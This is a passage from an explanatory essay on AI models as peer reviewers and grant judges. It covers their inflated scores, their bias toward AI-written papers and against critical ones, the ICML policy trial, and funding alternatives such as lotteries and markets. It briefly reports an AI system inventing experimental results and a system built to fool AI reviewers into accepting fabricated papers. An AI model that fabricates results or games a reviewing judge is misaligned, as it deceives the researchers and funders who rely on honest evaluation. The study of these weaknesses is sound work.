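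The two studies can't show that panels reject the proposals that would have become hits. The studies measure novelty differently, and the citation study includes only published work.

### How AI reviewers differ

AI reviewers tend to rate papers higher than people do. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences. Its average rating was 6.86, compared with 5.70 from people. With the cut-off that Zhu and colleagues derived from human ratings, it would have passed 479 of 500 papers that ICLR rejected.

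The model didn't inflate every rating equally, so a conference couldn't correct for the inflation just by raising its cut-off. ICLR papers that people rated 3.5 on average gained 2.48 points, while those rated 7.5 lost 0.34. This shrank a 4-point gap between weak and strong papers to about 1.2. Any imperfect judge would cause some shrinkage, but when scores are this close together, small and irrelevant differences can decide which papers are accepted.

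One such difference is who wrote the paper. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an AI system wrote a counterpart to each of 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, starting from the same keywords. The system made up its experimental results, though the team limited the improvements it could claim to those in the matching human paper. Three AI reviewers then scored both sets.

| AI reviewer | Average, human papers | Average, AI papers | Pairs the human paper won | Pairs the AI paper won |
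|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

As a check, annotators with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written what. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each pair received two judgements, so the percentages represent 17 votes against 10. If the annotators had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues also chose the pairs on which the AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper most, where an AI reviewer is most likely to have made a mistake. A more basic objection to the AI reviewers' scores is that nobody had run the experiments in the AI papers.

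The same study found a bias more directly relevant to unpopular ideas: AI reviewers underrated papers that expose a failure or risk in existing models instead of proposing a new method. Li and colleagues matched these critical papers with method papers that human reviewers had scored equally. All three AI reviewers scored the critical papers lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. Li and colleagues speculate that this happens because models are trained to give positive responses.

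AI reviewers may also overlook novelty that people notice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. Human reviewers penalised novelty in the medical school experiment, but the two results may not conflict. A proposal can seem fresh to readers without combining topics that nobody has combined before, and people may be put off only by new combinations of topics.

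### The name of the university

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an author's university affects an AI reviewer's judgments. They took ten published papers and attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer, producing 402,500 responses.

The model scored the same paper about 1% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer when the paper's author came from a less prestigious university. As reviewer, it also recommended rejection 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, but Howell and colleagues call such effects on rejection fragile. These penalties are small and come from one older model, and all ten papers had already passed peer review. A weak cue like university prestige might matter more for a borderline paper.

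Removing the author's name and university is an obvious remedy, but a model may still recognize whose paper it is, even though it hasn't heard the author give a talk, as a human reviewer might have. GPT-4o-mini at first correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, and it stopped only after Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts.

### What conferences have tried

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the ICML conference ran in 2026, when it received 24,661 submissions. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own reviews, but not to evaluate the paper. ICML assigned the policies at random for a subset of papers and reviewers.

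The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews were slightly longer under the permissive policy.

Many reviewers broke the rules, however. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it forbade. The trial therefore compared less AI help with more. Equal acceptance rates also don't show that the same sorts of papers got in, because the rate would have stayed the same if AI help had replaced unusual papers with an equal number of ordinary ones.

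In an earlier trial at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback on their draft reviews revised them. Kim and colleagues report that the revised reviews were longer and more informative. In both trials, people still made the decisions, so neither shows what would happen if a model replaced them.

### When authors adapt to the judge

A trial that lasts one season also can't show how authors will respond in the long run. Liu and colleagues model that response as a game. Authors choose between exploratory research and *acceptance-oriented* research, which they design to get past reviewers. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on shortcuts, such as polished writing or a familiar set of experiments. People and AI systems can take either role and make either choice.

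The model's key quantity is how much more an author gains from acceptance-oriented work than from exploratory work:

gap = a + b · y

Here y is the share of reviews that rely on shortcuts. The constant a is the gap when all reviewing is careful. It combines the lower cost of acceptance-oriented work with its advantage or disadvantage in getting accepted. The slope b measures how far shortcuts shift the chances of acceptance towards acceptance-oriented work. (Liu and colleagues write α and β, which have other meanings in earlier formulas.)

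In their example, an author gains 1 from an accepted paper and loses 0.2 by doing exploratory work or 0.1 by doing acceptance-oriented work. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while reviewers who use shortcuts accept 45% and 65% respectively. These values make a equal to −0.1 and b equal to 0.4.

| Reviews that use shortcuts | Author's gain from exploratory work | Author's gain from acceptance-oriented work |
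|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Once shortcuts make up more than a quarter of reviews, authors benefit more from acceptance-oriented work. The model also assumes that this work gives reviewers more to read and check, which makes shortcuts more attractive. In the example, reviewers prefer shortcuts once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. Each side's choice reinforces the other's, and the community can settle into either careful reviewing of exploratory work or hasty reviewing of work designed to please. In the second state, no individual has a reason to switch, because an author who did would get fewer papers accepted and a reviewer who did would only have more work.

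Both states have the same acceptance rate, 65%, so the number of publications wouldn't reveal the difference. The shift to acceptance-oriented papers is harmful only if we assume they are worth less to science than exploratory ones. If an exploratory paper is worth 1 and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the average value of a submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. If the acceptance-oriented paper is worth 1.2, the average rises to 0.78.

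Liu and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration, so a and b remain unmeasured. Some evidence supports parts of the mechanism. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers from a system designed to fool them. In *LLM-REVal*, having a language model reword 40% of a human paper, without changing its results, raised the average score AI reviewers gave it from 5.69 to 5.94. Authors can evidently gain by writing for AI reviewers. Estimating b would require comparing the acceptance rates of exploratory and acceptance-oriented papers under both kinds of reviewing.

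Even careful reviewing may not make exploratory papers the better choice for authors if AI makes acceptance-oriented papers much quicker to write. Suppose an author can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time one exploratory paper takes. If all the reviewers are careful, the author gains 0.70 from the two papers together and 0.45 from the exploratory one.

A journal or conference can try to break the cycle by guaranteeing careful review for some submissions, whatever other reviewers do. In the example, this works reliably only if the guarantee covers more than 75% of submissions. A large enough reward for careful reviewing would also work, and it could end once most people had changed their habits.

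### Five panels or five copies of one judge

Suppose a good but unusual idea has an 80% chance of rejection each time a panel considers it. If its author applies to five panels that decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the idea has a 67% chance of passing at least one. If all five funders use the same AI judge, and it gives the same verdict every time, the idea's chance stays at 20% however many of them the author applies to.

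Science relies heavily on second chances of this kind. Most manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected, for instance, later appeared elsewhere. If every journal used the same AI judge, researchers whose paper was rejected could only rewrite it to suit that judge.

Real panels are not fully independent, because their members have read the same textbooks. Suppose every panel always rejects the same half of good unusual ideas and has a 60% chance of rejecting each of the others. The average rejection rate is still 80%, but now only 46% of good unusual ideas pass at least one of five panels. The novelty penalty at the medical school suggests that panels do share some blind spots. But Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted. That inconsistency is unfair to individual authors, but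 it gives a rejected paper a real chance elsewhere.

Funders might not get the same effect from AI by using models from different companies. The three AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* came from different companies, yet all favoured AI-written papers and marked down critical ones. Liu and colleagues would not count agents that share a model or training data as independent confirmation of each other.

Giving rejected ideas a second panel review also gives bad ideas another chance to be accepted. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ideas are good and each panel rejects a bad idea 90% of the time.

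| | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, used by all five funders | 4 | 98 |
| At least one of five independent panels | 13 | 401 |

The five panels find more than three times as many good ideas, but a slightly smaller share of their picks are good. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a bad pick does. A single judge that accepted 70% of the good unusual ideas would find more of them than all five panels do. Its developers' corrections would apply everywhere it was used, but so would its blind spots.

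### Giving one reviewer the right to fund

A funder can also protect minority opinions within a single panel by changing how it combines reviewers' verdicts. The simplest way is to let any one reviewer fund a proposal over the others' objections. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 20% chance of supporting a good unusual proposal and a 10% chance of supporting a bad one.

| Rule | Funds a good unusual proposal | Funds a bad proposal |
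|---|---|---|
| At least three of five must support it | 6% | 0.9% |
| One supporter is enough | 67% | 41% |

If a funder let individual reviewers overrule the panel, it would have to limit how often they could do so, perhaps to one proposal per reviewer each year. The limit would also reveal strong preferences, because reviewers would save their one chance for a proposal they care about.

These percentages rest on assumed probabilities and don't show that reviewers would use the right well. The medical school experiment offers some indirect support. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, so most proposals probably had both admirers and critics. Boudreau and colleagues also think that the closest experts' rankings were more meaningful than the averages of larger, less expert groups. But those experts gave lower scores than other reviewers, apparently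 because they noticed more flaws, so they may not champion a long shot.

An AI judge can't play this role by itself. Five copies of it would spend all five picks on the same proposal.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners from those at random. If 100 proposals qualify and there is money for 20, each has a 20% chance. If the funder chose by rank instead, the top 20 would be certain of a grant and the other 80 would have no chance. The lottery is worthwhile only if the ranking among qualified proposals is mostly noise. The wide disagreement among reviewers at the medical school and at NeurIPS makes that plausible, though it isn't evidence that lotteries lead to better research.

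Liu and colleagues, building on an earlier proposal for research grants, suggest setting aside a limited share of support for such a draw. They did not include the draw in their simulations. It might weaken the feedback they worry about, because authors would gain nothing by polishing a proposal further once it cleared the threshold.

The threshold for entering the draw is the weak point. If an AI judge sets it and scores critical work half a point too low, it will exclude some critical proposals.

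### Funding by disagreement

Another option is to reserve some money for proposals that divide the reviewers. A proposal with scores of 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3 averages 5.4 and would lose to one with five 6s, but a funder that looked for disagreement would notice the two 9s.

But reviewers can disagree for reasons that have little to do with the proposal. At the medical school, reviewers who had never published on the diseases in question gave scores about 0.4 points higher than those who had. A mixed panel will therefore disagree somewhat about almost any proposal, and the funder would need to adjust for each reviewer's expertise and usual generosity. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers vary more in how often researchers cite them, but this doesn't show that reviewers disagree more about future successes, so it doesn't settle whether the method works. Testing the method would require individual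 reviewers' scores for many proposals and a record of what later came of the work.

This approach also does not help an idea that every reviewer rejects, and it fails if the reviewers are copies of one model, since they would rarely disagree.

### Markets for ideas

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes markets in which scientists and AI agents would trade resources for research. The paper argues that AI is making new hypotheses almost free while laboratory tests remain expensive, so science needs a better way to decide what to test. One aim is to keep the projects diverse.

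A market could give a confident minority more influence than a vote does. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if an idea works. Someone who thinks the idea has a 50% chance expects to make 40 cents on each contract, so they have a reason to buy, which pushes up the price. Even ninety sceptics could push it back down only by betting their own money against the idea.

But the contract pays out only if somebody tests the idea, and a low price may discourage funders from testing it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which prediction markets gave useful information about which published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. In such a market, the repeat experiment settles the bets. For new ideas, a funder would have to reserve some tests for those with low prices. A diversity objective could help choose which low-priced ideas to test, but like the bonuses for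 varied answers, it wouldn't separate good ideas from bad ones.

Reserving tests would also help a funder check its AI judge. A funder that supports only the judge's choices never learns what happens to the ideas it turned down, so it can't tell whether the judge is missing good ones. It could fund a random sample of the rejected ideas, but the sample would have to be large. If 2% of them are good, a sample of 50 will contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.
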